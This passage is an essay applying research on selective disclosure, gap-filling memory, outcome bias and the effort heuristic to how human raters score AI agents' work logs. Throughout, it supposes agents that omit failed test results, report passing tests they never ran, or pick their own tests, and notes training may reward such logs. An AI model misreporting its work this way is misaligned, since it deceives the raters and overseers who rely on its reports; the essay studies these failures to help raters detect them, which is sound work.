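Senders with high numbers almost always revealed them, but disclosure stalled at 2. Without feedback, a sender with a 2 had good reason to stay quiet, since the average guess after silence was above 2. Senders seem to have understood this. In the two groups without feedback, their expectations were close to the truth, and over 85% of their decisions fitted those expectations.

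Receivers did treat silence as bad news. If they had ignored it, they would have guessed 3. Without feedback, they went about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average, but that figure combines two kinds of people. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, they found that most either had roughly correct beliefs or guessed almost as though silence revealed nothing. Enke found a similar split with an indifferent computer.

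Some of the excess was ordinary noise. Receivers who saw a reported 1 still guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, partly because nobody could guess below 1. Jin and colleagues used the guesses about reported numbers to estimate receivers' confusion and generosity towards the sender, and found that these could not explain the guesses after silence. Receivers' stated beliefs also support naivety as the explanation. Asked how often senders had reported a 2, receivers said 27% to 32%, but the true figures were 42% to 50%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3, so they assumed that too many of the unreported numbers were middling.

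In an extra task with ten times the usual payoff, receivers still lost about as large a share of what they could have earned. Having played the sender did not help either, which is harder to explain. People who had hidden low numbers themselves still guessed too high when another sender withheld a number.

The result has held up in other sessions. In a version with ten numbers, the average guess after silence was 3.4, while the true average was 2.6. Another 212 people at New York University guessed 2.08 on average when the true average was 1.63, a gap about as large as the one at Harvard. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) treated excessive optimism about withheld information as established for a single attribute, then tested products with several.

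### What feedback changed

With feedback, receivers' error shrank from about 0.3 in the first 30 rounds to almost nothing in the last 15, when their average guess was 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders also gradually disclosed more of their 2s. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were off by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.59 in the last 15.

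Surprisingly few corrections were enough. People in the feedback group were receivers in about half the rounds, and senders stayed silent in about a third of rounds, so by round 30 a typical receiver had faced a silent sender only about five times. People had also seen others' guesses while playing as senders. Still, the feedback was unusually good because it came at once and gave the exact number the sender had hidden.

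Statistics about senders in general were a poor substitute. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the people in the two changing-role groups how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. From these figures, participants could calculate the average withheld number exactly. Over five more rounds, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group with it. Neither change was statistically reliable, and both were in the wrong direction. An early VoxEU column about this research recommended publishing disclosure rates as an effective remedy, but the figures in the revised paper don't support that.

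Telling raters that "agents omit failed tests 60% of the time" might therefore not help much. To use that fact, a rater has to combine it with how often tests fail and how often agents omit passed tests. On this evidence, showing raters what happened in particular cases where an agent didn't report a test result looks more promising.

### Films that critics did not see

Film studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes withhold it. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States and found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more than others, after allowing for quality and other differences. By the unravelling argument, withholding a film should gain the studio nothing, because audiences should take it as a sign that the film is bad.

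Critics eventually gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. The same team's second paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), explains the extra revenue by supposing that people stop reasoning after a step or two. Someone who takes no steps assumes a withheld film is average and guesses 50. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would withhold films below 50 and guesses 25. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to a guess of 0, but few people seem to get that far.

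Studios choose which films to withhold, so the extra revenue might have another cause. Brown and colleagues say their regressions don't prove causation, and the premium was clear in 2006–2009 but not in 2000–2005. They considered whether unusually good trailers explained the premium, but heavy marketing was associated with lower revenue for these films. Two other patterns fit the idea that audiences guessed wrong. Viewers rated withheld films about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films, as disappointed people would. The premium was also weaker in countries where a film usually opened later, after American reviews had come out.

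Brown and colleagues acknowledge that many moviegoers probably never knew a film had opened without reviews. Even if audiences did guess wrong, some may have lacked suspicion only because they hadn't noticed that reviews were missing. The laboratory receivers, by contrast, all saw the blank and misjudged what it meant.

Studios withheld about 6% of films from critics in the first half of the decade and 18% in the second. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first underestimated how naive audiences were, then learned faster than audiences did. A studio knows its ticket sales within days of every release, while a moviegoer sees a few films a year and may not connect a bad one with the missing reviews.

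### True but vague

A sender can also hide a poor result by being vague. A college ranked tenth can truthfully advertise itself as a "top ten" college, which groups it with the college ranked first. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied such messages with 158 people in Munich. Quality ran from 0 to 5. In one condition senders could disclose only the exact number or nothing, and in the other they could give any range that included the true number.

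For a sender whose number is 2, the most flattering true range is "2 to 5". A naive receiver guesses the middle of that range, 3.5. A suspicious receiver guesses 2, reasoning that a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5". At most levels, senders chose the range from their own number up to 5 more often than any other message.

Receivers again fell into two groups, with many guessing the bottom of the range and many guessing the exact middle. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated, meaning they hardly ever gave the naive answer, and the rest as naive. On a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top), the average guess after a vague message or silence was 0.25, while the average true value was 0.13. Everyone understood exact disclosures correctly.

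The condition without ranges was close to Jin and colleagues' game, and it produced the same error. After silence, people guessed about 1.65 on average, when the truth was 1.25. They got feedback after each of the 15 rounds, and their guesses improved as they played.

Banning vague messages reduced the share of rounds in which senders disclosed something from 75% to 52%, but naive receivers made smaller mistakes. Across all receivers, the gain in accuracy was reliable only when Deversi and colleagues left out rounds in which senders had acted against their own interests.

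Experts also use vague language when they have something to gain. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), people could communicate an estimate in numbers or in words. Incentives to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words, and the words did persuade their readers. In one of the two experiments, academic researchers described findings to policymakers. An agent might similarly write in its log that "most tests pass", and a rater who assumes this means 90% when only 55% passed is making the naive receiver's mistake of being too trusting.

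Senders can mislead even with precise evidence if they have plenty to choose from. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) let senders pick verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and found that picking favourable items often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did. In a 2024 version of the paper, they report that some receivers didn't fully account for this selection. A rater might be suspicious of a log that doesn't mention tests, yet still be too trusting of one that lists five passing runs and omits the other thirty-five.

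### When suspicion is unwelcome

People also seem less suspicious when suspicion would lead to a conclusion they dislike. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had 464 people in Berlin take an intelligence test and then play a disclosure game with vague messages and no feedback. The hidden number was, for some receivers, their own test rank in a group of five and, for others, a meaningless rank based on random numbers.

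In one version, the sender earned more when the receiver guessed a better rank. A sender might disclose that the rank was "1, 2, 3 or 4", and a suspicious receiver should conclude that it was 4. Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, with 1 for the fully suspicious answer. Suspicion averaged 0.58 when the rank was meaningless and 0.47 when it concerned the receiver's own intelligence. The logic and the payoffs were identical, so receivers were presumably less suspicious about their intelligence because they didn't want to have ranked fourth. The effect was stronger for the worst ranks.

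In the reverse version, the sender wanted the receiver to guess a worse rank, so suspicion led to a flattering conclusion. The average was 0.64 for the meaningless rank and about 0.69 for the intelligence rank, a difference too small to be reliable. Hagenbach and Saucet propose two explanations for the lower suspicion in the first version. People may work out the suspicious answer and then talk themselves out of it, or they may stop reasoning early when they don't like the conclusion they are approaching.

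Raters may have their own reasons to hope that an agent did well. A developer may be rating a model they helped to train, and a user may have a deadline that depends on the code working. These motives differ somewhat from wanting to be clever, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, the raters who most want the agent to have succeeded will be the least likely to question what it left out.

### Agents that control their own display

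The senders in these experiments knew what they were hiding and roughly what they would gain. An agent can leave out a failure without knowing either, just as the robot hand fooled its raters without a plan. If runs whose logs leave out a failed test score higher than runs that show it, training will make such logs more common. The inference from an agent's silence depends on how often it is silent after a failure and after a success. Motive matters only by affecting those rates, so a rater may be wrong to feel that suspicion is out of place towards a program with no obvious motive.

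The problem is harder when raters don't know that the agent has any control over what they see. Jin and colleagues told their receivers exactly what a blank meant, but a rater may assume that a blank in an agent's log comes from a length limit. That rater has no reason to be suspicious, even if the agent discarded the output.

The other assumptions are doubtful too. An agent's self-report can be false, whereas disclosures in these games were always true. Disclosing more can lower an agent's rating if raters mark agents down for long reports. And the agent may have nothing to disclose because it never ran the tests. Dye's uninformed senders were no worse than average, so their silence was not very suspicious, but an agent that skipped its tests has probably done worse work than one that ran them. So raters should usually not assume the worst, though they have less reason for leniency than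 in Dye's case.

A good reputation could make people even less suspicious of silence. *When Public Signals Backfire* (2026) tested what happens when receivers also see a public signal related to the hidden quality. When the signal was more favourable, receivers guessed higher after silence and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. A strong benchmark score might have the same effect if raters give a well-regarded model the benefit of the doubt when a result is missing.

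Raters differ most from laboratory participants in the feedback they get. During training, an agent's behaviour adjusts to the scores it receives, much as studios responded to their takings, but the rater usually moves on to the next trajectory without learning what the agent left out of the last one. Jin and colleagues expect people to learn about products that reveal their quality quickly, such as crunchy cereal, but not about the fat content of salad dressing. Agents' work varies in the same way. A user soon finds out that a web page doesn't load, but may never discover that the agent didn't open a source it cited. A rater who scores a thousand trajectories without this feedback is in a similar position to the no-feedback groups, who learned very little from experience.

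If raters were too trusting in this way, their average score for trajectories that show no test result would be higher than if they knew what had happened. A researcher could check this by establishing what happened in a random sample of these trajectories and comparing the two averages. The informed average depends on both how much the agent hides and how often it had nothing to report, so the comparison doesn't require anyone to assume that a missing result means the worst.

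Raters can score silent trajectories lower than the others and still score them too high, so comparing the two groups can hide the problem. Suppose that on a five-point scale raters give an average of 3.6 overall and 3.1 to silent trajectories that really deserve 2.4. The raters appear suspicious, but they are still 0.7 too generous. Part of that excess might be general leniency, which they would also show toward trajectories of similar quality that do include their test results. If they overscore those by 0.2, then about 0.5 of the excess comes from the silence. The calculation is worth repeating for each rater, because an average excess of 0.5 could come from half the panel reading silence correctly and the other half scoring a full point too high.

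## Filling gaps with the steps one expects

The receivers in the disclosure games could see that a number was missing, but people often fill a gap in the middle of a familiar sequence without noticing, and some later believe they saw the missing step. A rater who does this may credit an agent with a step that the display didn't show and that the agent may never have taken. Psychologists have studied this with films, stories and drawings of rooms, but none of the studies described here used agent logs.

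### The missing kick

Event completion is the tendency to remember a moment that was missing from an otherwise coherent event. In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed 58 people videos of about thirty seconds in which someone launched an object, for example by kicking a ball or putting a golf ball. Half of each person's videos lacked the moment of contact. The missing part averaged a little over a third of a second, and the researchers edited the videos to flow naturally without it.

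After the gap, one group saw the ball fly off, and another saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. A third group saw the same footage as the first, but in four or five pieces played in reverse order. Everyone then looked at still pictures and said whether each one had appeared in the video. Strickland and Keil later repeated the experiment with new videos and another 58 people. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to the picture of the contact when the video had left it out.

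| What viewers saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The ball's flight after the gap | 74% | 55% |
| Irrelevant footage after the gap | 51% | 28% |
| The flight, but with the pieces out of order | 47% | 27% |

The groups did about equally well on the other pictures, so seeing the ball fly had not simply made people more likely to say yes. The error also appeared quickly. In the first experiment, people wrongly said yes 78% of the time when the contact picture came up about one second after the video ended.

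The 74% is a little misleading on its own, since about half of the answers were wrong even when nothing after the gap implied a kick. Seeing the ball's flight raised the share of wrong answers by 23 to 28 percentage points. These viewers were right that the person in the video had kicked the ball, but they mistakenly believed they had seen the kick.

### What sets it off

In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) tested whether people do better when they know what to look for. They told 64 students that half of the clips, all from a Swiss football match, would lack the moment when a player touches or releases the ball, and showed them drawings of that moment. The students pressed a key as soon as they saw it or, in another part of the experiment, rated after each clip how sure they were that it had been there.

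The warning did not prevent the error. Students who saw the ball flying after the gap reported more contacts that weren't there than students who saw an unrelated scene, such as players getting ready for a free kick. The two groups were about equally good at spotting real contacts. The first group was somewhat less confident in general, but Papenmeier and colleagues found no extra drop in confidence on the clips where false reports were common.

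A second experiment tested whether viewers predict the kick from the run-up or infer it from the flight. In half of the clips, a blank white screen replaced everything after the gap. If viewers were predicting the kick, false reports should have risen even with the blank screen, but they rose only when the ball was shown in flight. Viewers apparently inferred the kick from the flight. Papenmeier and colleagues add that asking students to watch for missing contacts may have discouraged them from predicting, so the result does not rule out prediction elsewhere.

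Expertise didn't help either. In *Seeing the unseen?*, Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016) tested elite referees, players and novices, and all three groups filled in missing contacts. The research was prompted by a German Bundesliga match in which the ball entered the goal through a hole in the side netting, but the referee was sure it had crossed the line.

People are more likely to fill in a missing moment when the next shot shows its effect. In *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020) used animations of unfamiliar machinery in which, for example, a bar swings towards a ball and the next shot shows the ball knocking over a cylinder. People falsely recognised the missing moment 71% of the time, compared with 38% when the next shot contained no ball and the cylinders just pumped up and down. Since the machinery was unfamiliar,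 people don't need to know a particular kind of event to complete it.

Kominsky and colleagues then tested the effects of the ball and its impact separately. When the ball was visible after the gap, people falsely recognised the launch about 65% of the time, with no clear difference between trials where it hit something and trials where it didn't. When the ball was absent, the rate was about 38%, even if the cylinder fell over as though something had struck it. In a third experiment, with filmed actions, replacing a dart with a ball of paper after the cut did not detectably change the rate of false recognition, although people usually noticed the swap. Skipping about a second of the flight reduced the rate from 78% to 68%.

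These results cast doubt on applying this research directly to text logs. A video of a robot arm reaching for a cup, followed by a shot of the cup moving through the air, has the continuous motion that seems to matter. A log that jumps from an edit to the words "all tests pass" has only the consequence, like the cylinder that fell over with no ball in sight. A rater may well conclude that the tests ran, but this research gives little reason to think the rater will remember seeing them run.

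It is also unclear how long a gap people will bridge. Papenmeier and colleagues asked another group to mark where one event ended and the next began, and found signs that viewers no longer joined the two halves of a clip when about 0.36 seconds were missing. But Strickland and Keil had removed slightly more than that on average, and their viewers still filled the gap. *How does it end?* (2024) reports that viewers also filled gaps in longer events made up of several smaller ones, provided they saw the ending. The researchers warn that sports highlights and other edited summaries could mislead people in this way. An edited clip of an agent's work would carry the same risk if it kept the start and end of each task and cut the middle.

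### Steps that go without saying

Memory for stories is a closer comparison for a rater who reads logs. Psychologists call a person's general knowledge of a routine, such as eating in a restaurant, a script. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) first checked that people share scripts by asking students to list what usually happens in a few everyday situations. For the restaurant, 33 students listed 730 actions in total, and all but four were also listed by at least one other student.

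The researchers then wrote stories of about eight lines, each using only some of the roughly twenty actions in a script. In one, John feels ill and decides to see the doctor. He checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines and undresses when the nurse asks him to. The doctor is very nice to him and eventually prescribes some pills, and John goes home. The story never mentions an examination.

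Eighteen students read 18 such stories, spent twenty minutes on another task, and then wrote down each story as exactly as they could. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were in the script but not in the story. The share was 31% when they had also read one similar story, such as a visit to a chiropractor in addition to a visit to a dentist, and 28% when they had also read two.

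Half an hour after reading, another 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). They gave about 5.5 to sentences from the stories and 1.8 to false ones. Sentences describing steps from the script that the story had left out got 3.9 when students had read one story of that kind, 4.6 after two and 4.8 after three. Students were therefore unsure whether they had read the missing step after one story, and leaned more towards thinking they had after reading similar ones. This happened even with steps that none of the stories mentioned, although the researchers had not designed the experiment for that comparison.

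Bower and colleagues explain this with two kinds of memory. A reader stores the sentences of the particular story and also activates the general script. As memory of the sentences fades, the reader judges more by how active the matching step in the script is, and similar stories will have activated that step too.

Similarly, a rater who scores thirty coding runs in an afternoon may later credit one with a test run that never happened, if most of the other logs included one. The risk should be greatest when raters score a batch from memory or write their comments afterwards. A rater who still has the log open can check it, but has little reason to if they already think they remember a test run.

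People can also misremember the order of steps. When a story told some steps out of order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order. A coding agent might run its tests, see them pass, and then make one more edit that breaks something. Even with a complete log, a rater who remembers the edit as coming before the tests will think the final code passed.

Bower and colleagues found that readers recalled departures from a script better than routine actions when the departures interfered with the character's goal. A rater is therefore likely to remember a crash or an error message, but a skipped step leaves no such event to remember.

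### Working back from traces

People are often right to fill gaps, and they can be good at it. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people 23 floor plans of a small room. Each plan had up to three doors, three corners a visitor might have been heading for, and a pile of cookie crumbs the visitor had dropped. Participants rated how likely it was that the visitor had used each door and had been heading for each corner.

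The researchers compared these ratings with a model that considers every possible route:

P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(crumbs | route) × P(route | door, goal)

The Σ sums the product of the last two terms over all routes. The last term gives high probability to efficient routes, because the model assumes that people don't wander. The middle term serves as the display rule. It treats the crumbs as equally likely to have fallen on any square of the route, so the chance that they landed on a particular square is 1 in 5 for a five-square route and 1 in 10 for a ten-square route, which makes the shorter route twice as likely if everything else is equal.

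People's average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. A statistical model that used only simple features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached 0.49. When Lopez-Brau and colleagues marked where a visitor had gone on nine earlier occasions, people took this into account too, and the correlation was 0.91. Their ratings matched the model less closely, at 0.76, when they judged whether two piles of crumbs came from one visitor or two.

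A high correlation with the model means that people reasoned sensibly from the assumptions they had been given. It doesn't mean they were right about real visitors, since there were none. They had read in the instructions that each visitor went straight to one goal, and nobody had placed the crumbs to create an impression. An agent that skips a step breaks the first assumption, and one that writes its own report breaks the second.

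Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events*, checked people's guesses against what actually happened in a story. They had 36 people watch segments of a television drama, each about two minutes long, and write what they thought had happened just before or would happen next. Another 37 people did the same with a different series.

People were not reliably better at guessing the segment just before the one they had watched than the segment just after it. But their guesses often included more distant events. When Xu and colleagues counted those as well, guesses about the past matched 1.6 times as many story events as guesses about the future in the first experiment and four times as many in the second. Guesses about the past also included fewer events that never happened in the story.

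Much of this advantage came from dialogue. Characters referred to past events 52 times and future events 30 times in the first series, and 46 and 7 times in the second. Viewers were far more likely to infer a past event if a character had mentioned it. Some of the advantage remained for events that no character mentioned, partly because viewers could work out what had happened around the events characters did mention.

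The odds that someone would name a given event were about 22 times higher when they had watched the segment than when they were guessing, even with a list of the characters in it. The references that Xu and colleagues counted also corresponded to real events in the story, so viewers were right to rely on them. An agent's self-report provides the same kind of clue, but it can describe what the agent planned to do instead of what it did.

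### When the consequence appears without the step

People seem to make mistakes in the film and story experiments but reason well in the crumbs experiment, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Strickland and Keil asked whether people had seen the kick, while Lopez-Brau and colleagues asked what had probably happened. Someone who fills in a kick they didn't see would get the first question wrong but the second right, because footballs don't fly off by themselves. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes pills has usually examined the patient.

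Raters who fill in an unseen step will probably be right when the step's usual result seldom appears without it. This is often true of physical effects but much less so of written statements. Suppose a coding agent edits a file and then reports that the tests pass. A rater who sees only the edit and the report can easily assume that the agent ran the tests and saw them pass, since that is what normally happens between the two, but an agent can write the same report without running anything.

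How often the rater is wrong depends on the agent's habits. In the table below, each agent does 100 jobs. When it runs the tests, they pass 80% of the time, and it reports any failures honestly.

| The agent's habit | Tests passed and it says so | No tests, but it says they passed | Share of "tests pass" reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the tests in 10 jobs and admits it | 72 | 0 | 100% |
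| Skips them in 10 jobs and reports a pass anyway | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Skips them in 50 jobs and reports a pass anyway | 40 | 50 | 44% |

A rater who always assumes the agent ran the tests will be right every time about the first agent and wrong more than half the time about the third. The edit and the report can look identical for all three agents. Knowing how the agent being judged usually behaves would help, and the experiment with earlier visits suggests that people can use such information when they have it. But a rater used to the first agent would have the wrong expectations for the third.

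Using the code later may not correct the rater either. Suppose, generously, that the code would have passed in 80% of the jobs where the agent skipped the tests. Then the code works in 40 of the third agent's 50 untested jobs and in all 40 of its tested ones. That is 80 of the 90 jobs where the agent reported a pass, or 89%, although the agent ran the tests in fewer than half of them. A user who finds that the code nearly always works will probably go on believing that the agent tests it.

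The white-screen experiment suggests that the false report does more harm than the omission. If the log stops after the edit, the rater has no reported result from which to infer a test run, and may be more likely to notice that no tests ran. Papenmeier and colleagues advise people who review videos, such as referees, to cover what follows an action while they judge it. For agent logs, that would mean hiding the final message until the rater has noted which steps the log contains. For the tests, that note should cite the command that ran them and its output.

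## Guessing at unseen work from results and visible effort

A rater who can't see how an agent worked can usually see what it produced, and often some sign of effort, such as a long log. Both can be evidence about the hidden steps. The experiments below suggest that people often give such evidence too much weight, though they involved doctors, gamblers, job candidates and websites rather than AI agents.

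### How much a good result should count

Suppose a rater thinks an agent is equally likely to have worked carefully or carelessly, and sees only whether the result is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent worked carefully then depends on how difficult the task is. The success rates here are invented.

| Task | Careful work succeeds | Careless work succeeds | Confidence in careful work after success | Confidence in careful work after failure |
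|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Moderate | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Success on the hard task is strong evidence of care, but success on the easy task should barely move the rater's estimate from 50%, because careless work nearly always succeeds there too.

The result should count for less when the rater has seen more of the process. In the moderate task, a rater who has read most of the log might already be 95% sure that the agent was careful. A good result would raise that to 97%, and a bad one would lower it to 83%. A rater who knows for certain how the agent worked and what information it had at the time should not let the result change their view of its care.

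Outcome bias is the tendency to let a decision's result affect how we judge it, even when the result adds no relevant information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, argue that people who use outcomes to judge decisions aren't necessarily biased, because an outcome is fair evidence when the decision maker may have known something the judge doesn't. To test for bias, a researcher has to give the judge everything the decision maker knew and vary only the outcome.

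### The same decision with different luck

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

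The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision.

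Sound inference could explain part of the gap for physicians. The replication's scenario left out who performed the operation, and in one of Baron and Hershey's pilot studies people mentioned surgical skill as a reason to consider the outcome. But patients don't perform the operation, so surgical skill can't explain the gap for them.

People disagreed about whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight students, and the seven who said outcomes should not count still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome probably or definitely should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it was right to consider the outcome. A warning about outcome bias may therefore have little effect on raters who don't regard the bias as a mistake.

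In Baron and Hershey's study, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel settles the gamble, so hidden skill is a less plausible explanation for the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the gamble when he turned it down, with 15.1 for taking the $200 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

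In the last experiment, the outcome led some people to prefer the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class on decision making, which Baron taught, to imagine another student picking card decks on their behalf. A red card would win both of them $20. In one version, the student drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that suggested the mystery deck had more red cards than black, and sensible if the first card was black. But after reading that the student had won both times, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

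Baron and Hershey suggest several causes of the effect. A death during surgery draws attention to the arguments against operating, though their measurements suggest this explains only part of the effect. Some people treated luck as a lasting trait of the decision maker. Others may have applied too broadly the sensible rule that bad results often come from bad decisions.

### Judging effort that is in plain view

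*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) tested the bias with real money. One player started with one winning number and won $6 if a die showed any of their winning numbers. A second player, the agent in the economic sense of someone who acts for another, could buy the first player up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The first player saw exactly how many the agent had bought and could then take up to $4 from the agent, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

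The roll gave the first player no new information about the agent's effort. Still, players who had won took $0.67 less from the agent, while each extra number the agent bought reduced the punishment by only $0.36. Winning therefore reduced the punishment about as much as two extra numbers did. In a version where players saw the roll only after deciding, each number bought reduced the punishment by $0.57, which suggests that seeing the result had drawn players' attention away from effort. However, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

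Brownback and Kuhn also recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll. These judges took $0.28 less from lucky agents and $0.20 less for each number bought, so disappointment over losing $6 can't be the whole explanation.

In a task closer to a rater's, another 100 people saw one round of an agent's play and guessed how many numbers the agent had bought on average over 13 rounds, 12 of them unseen. Each number bought in the visible round raised the guess by 0.46. A lucky roll raised it by 0.16, so people treated luck in the round they saw as evidence that the agent had worked harder in the rounds they didn't see.

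Brownback and Kuhn regard such beliefs as one cause of outcome bias, though their figures suggest a fairly small one. A lucky roll affected guesses about a third as much as a bought number did, but it affected the outside judges' punishments 1.4 times as much. If punishment simply followed beliefs about the agent's usual effort, the two ratios should be about the same. So a rater might judge the hidden work almost correctly and still give a score that depends on luck.

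Few players protected themselves from the bias. When they could choose whether to see the roll before deciding, almost 90% looked if it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. When agents controlled the information, they revealed 85% of good rolls but only 46% of bad ones. Hiding the outcome from raters until they have judged the process would probably work better as a fixed rule than as an option.

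Some of this matters less for training than it seems to, because luck that is independent of what the agent does averages out over thousands of ratings. It makes scores noisier but doesn't reward bad habits. Ratings can reward a bad habit when an action usually turns out slightly better and occasionally much worse. Loewenfeld, in a seminar abstract, proposes a model in which outcome bias leads people to reward the action they like least when it is the one most likely to produce the better outcome. For example, if a coding agent that skips backups finishes sooner in 99 runs and destroys the data in the hundredth, the one bottom score can't offset the 99 slightly better ones.

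### Credit for easy conditions

A result also depends on how hard the task was. Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain what people do by their lasting qualities, even when the situation explains most of it. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic demonstration from 1977, in which researchers randomly assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote hard questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants failed to answer most of them. Observers concluded that the quizmasters knew more. An agent that writes its own tests and then passes them has a similar advantage, because it chose what to be tested on.

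Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, studied the bias in professionals who select candidates. In their first study, 23 admissions professionals judged nine fictional applicants from colleges of similar quality. The colleges' average grades were 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6, and each applicant was 0.3 below, at or 0.3 above their own college's average. The professionals saw both the applicant's grades and the college's average. They admitted 72% of applicants from the lenient colleges and 12% of those from the strict ones. An applicant who was below average at a lenient college had a 30% chance of admission, slightly better than the 26% for one who was above average at a strict college.

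The error was much smaller when 129 executives rated airport managers for promotion. Flights left on time 85% of the time at easy airports and 70% at hard ones, and the executives could see each airport's record from before the manager arrived. They rated equally good managers about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, at easy airports. Beating an airport's own average by five percentage points raised a manager's rating by about 1.3 points, so the 15-percentage-point difference between airports would have raised it by almost four if the executives had ignored how hard each airport was. By this rough calculation, they corrected for over 80% of the difference.

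Participants in the first two studies may have had sensible reasons to prefer people from easy settings. For example, the professionals may have doubted that the colleges were equally good, and going from 85% to 90% on time may be harder than going from 70% to 75%. Swift and colleagues therefore ran a third study in which the easy conditions were plainly arbitrary. Contestants had guessed people's weights from ten photographs. The researchers told participants that they had randomly picked three of the six contestants for strict marking, which required a guess within 4 pounds, and had marked the other three leniently, allowing 30 pounds. Participants then chose the three contestants they expected to do best in a new round, where guesses had to be within 10 pounds.

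Of the contestants the 156 participants chose, 81% had received lenient marks. The participants could see every guess beside the true weight, so they could have ignored the marks and compared the errors themselves. They were working quickly for small rewards, though, and they lost little by the mistake. The contestants they chose averaged 3.56 right answers out of ten in the new round, while the three most accurate contestants averaged 3.67.

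Real admissions data show the same pattern, though the cause is less certain. Swift and colleagues analysed applications to four American MBA programmes. Among applicants who were equally far above or below their own college's average grade, those from a college whose average was 0.17 points higher had 31% higher odds of a better decision. This estimate controls for test scores and college rankings, but colleges that graded leniently may have had other strengths, and admissions offices may not have known every college's average.

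Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other work, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in joint papers, Don Moore says that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the four studies. A message from the authors on the site says they have no reason to doubt the data.

Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. *Ability or luck*, a systematic review of how people explain others' success, found only partial support for the view that people systematically ignore luck, and concluded that context matters a great deal. People also differ in how well they correct for the difficulty of a job when judging performance, and Scopelliti and colleagues built a questionnaire that predicts this. They also found that making information about the circumstances easier to process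 helped the people most prone to correcting too little.

Raters of agents often lack even the information that these participants had but didn't use. A coding agent may succeed because its task was a common exercise, because the repository already contained a nearly finished fix, or because a user corrected it halfway through. If the rater thinks the task was hard when hidden help made it easy, their confidence in careful work rises to 86% after the success in the table above, when it should be 51%. Telling raters about the help might not be enough, since participants in the weight-guessing study knew exactly who had the advantage and favoured them anyway. Showing raters how often other agents succeed under the same conditions would at least give them something to compare with.

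### When the work is on show

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues reported in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) that people rated the same poem, painting or suit of armour more highly when they believed the maker had spent more time and effort on it. The effect was stronger when quality was harder to assess. This is a concern when people judge agents, because raters most need such a cue when they can't check the work.

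*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports a related effect with software. In five experiments, people used simulated travel and dating websites, some of which signalled that they were working while the user waited. People could prefer such a site to one that returned the same results instantly, an effect Buell and Norton call the labour illusion. Users could see the results in both cases, so the display of work gave them no reason to think one set was better.

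Those users were not necessarily wrong about the results. They were judging how much they valued a service, and people may reasonably like to feel that someone is working for them. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2015) reports that customers who could watch employees at work perceived more effort, appreciated the employees more and valued the service more. A rater judging whether an agent's answer is correct does not have that reason to reward visible effort. Neither study shows how far visible effort would sway a judgement of correctness.

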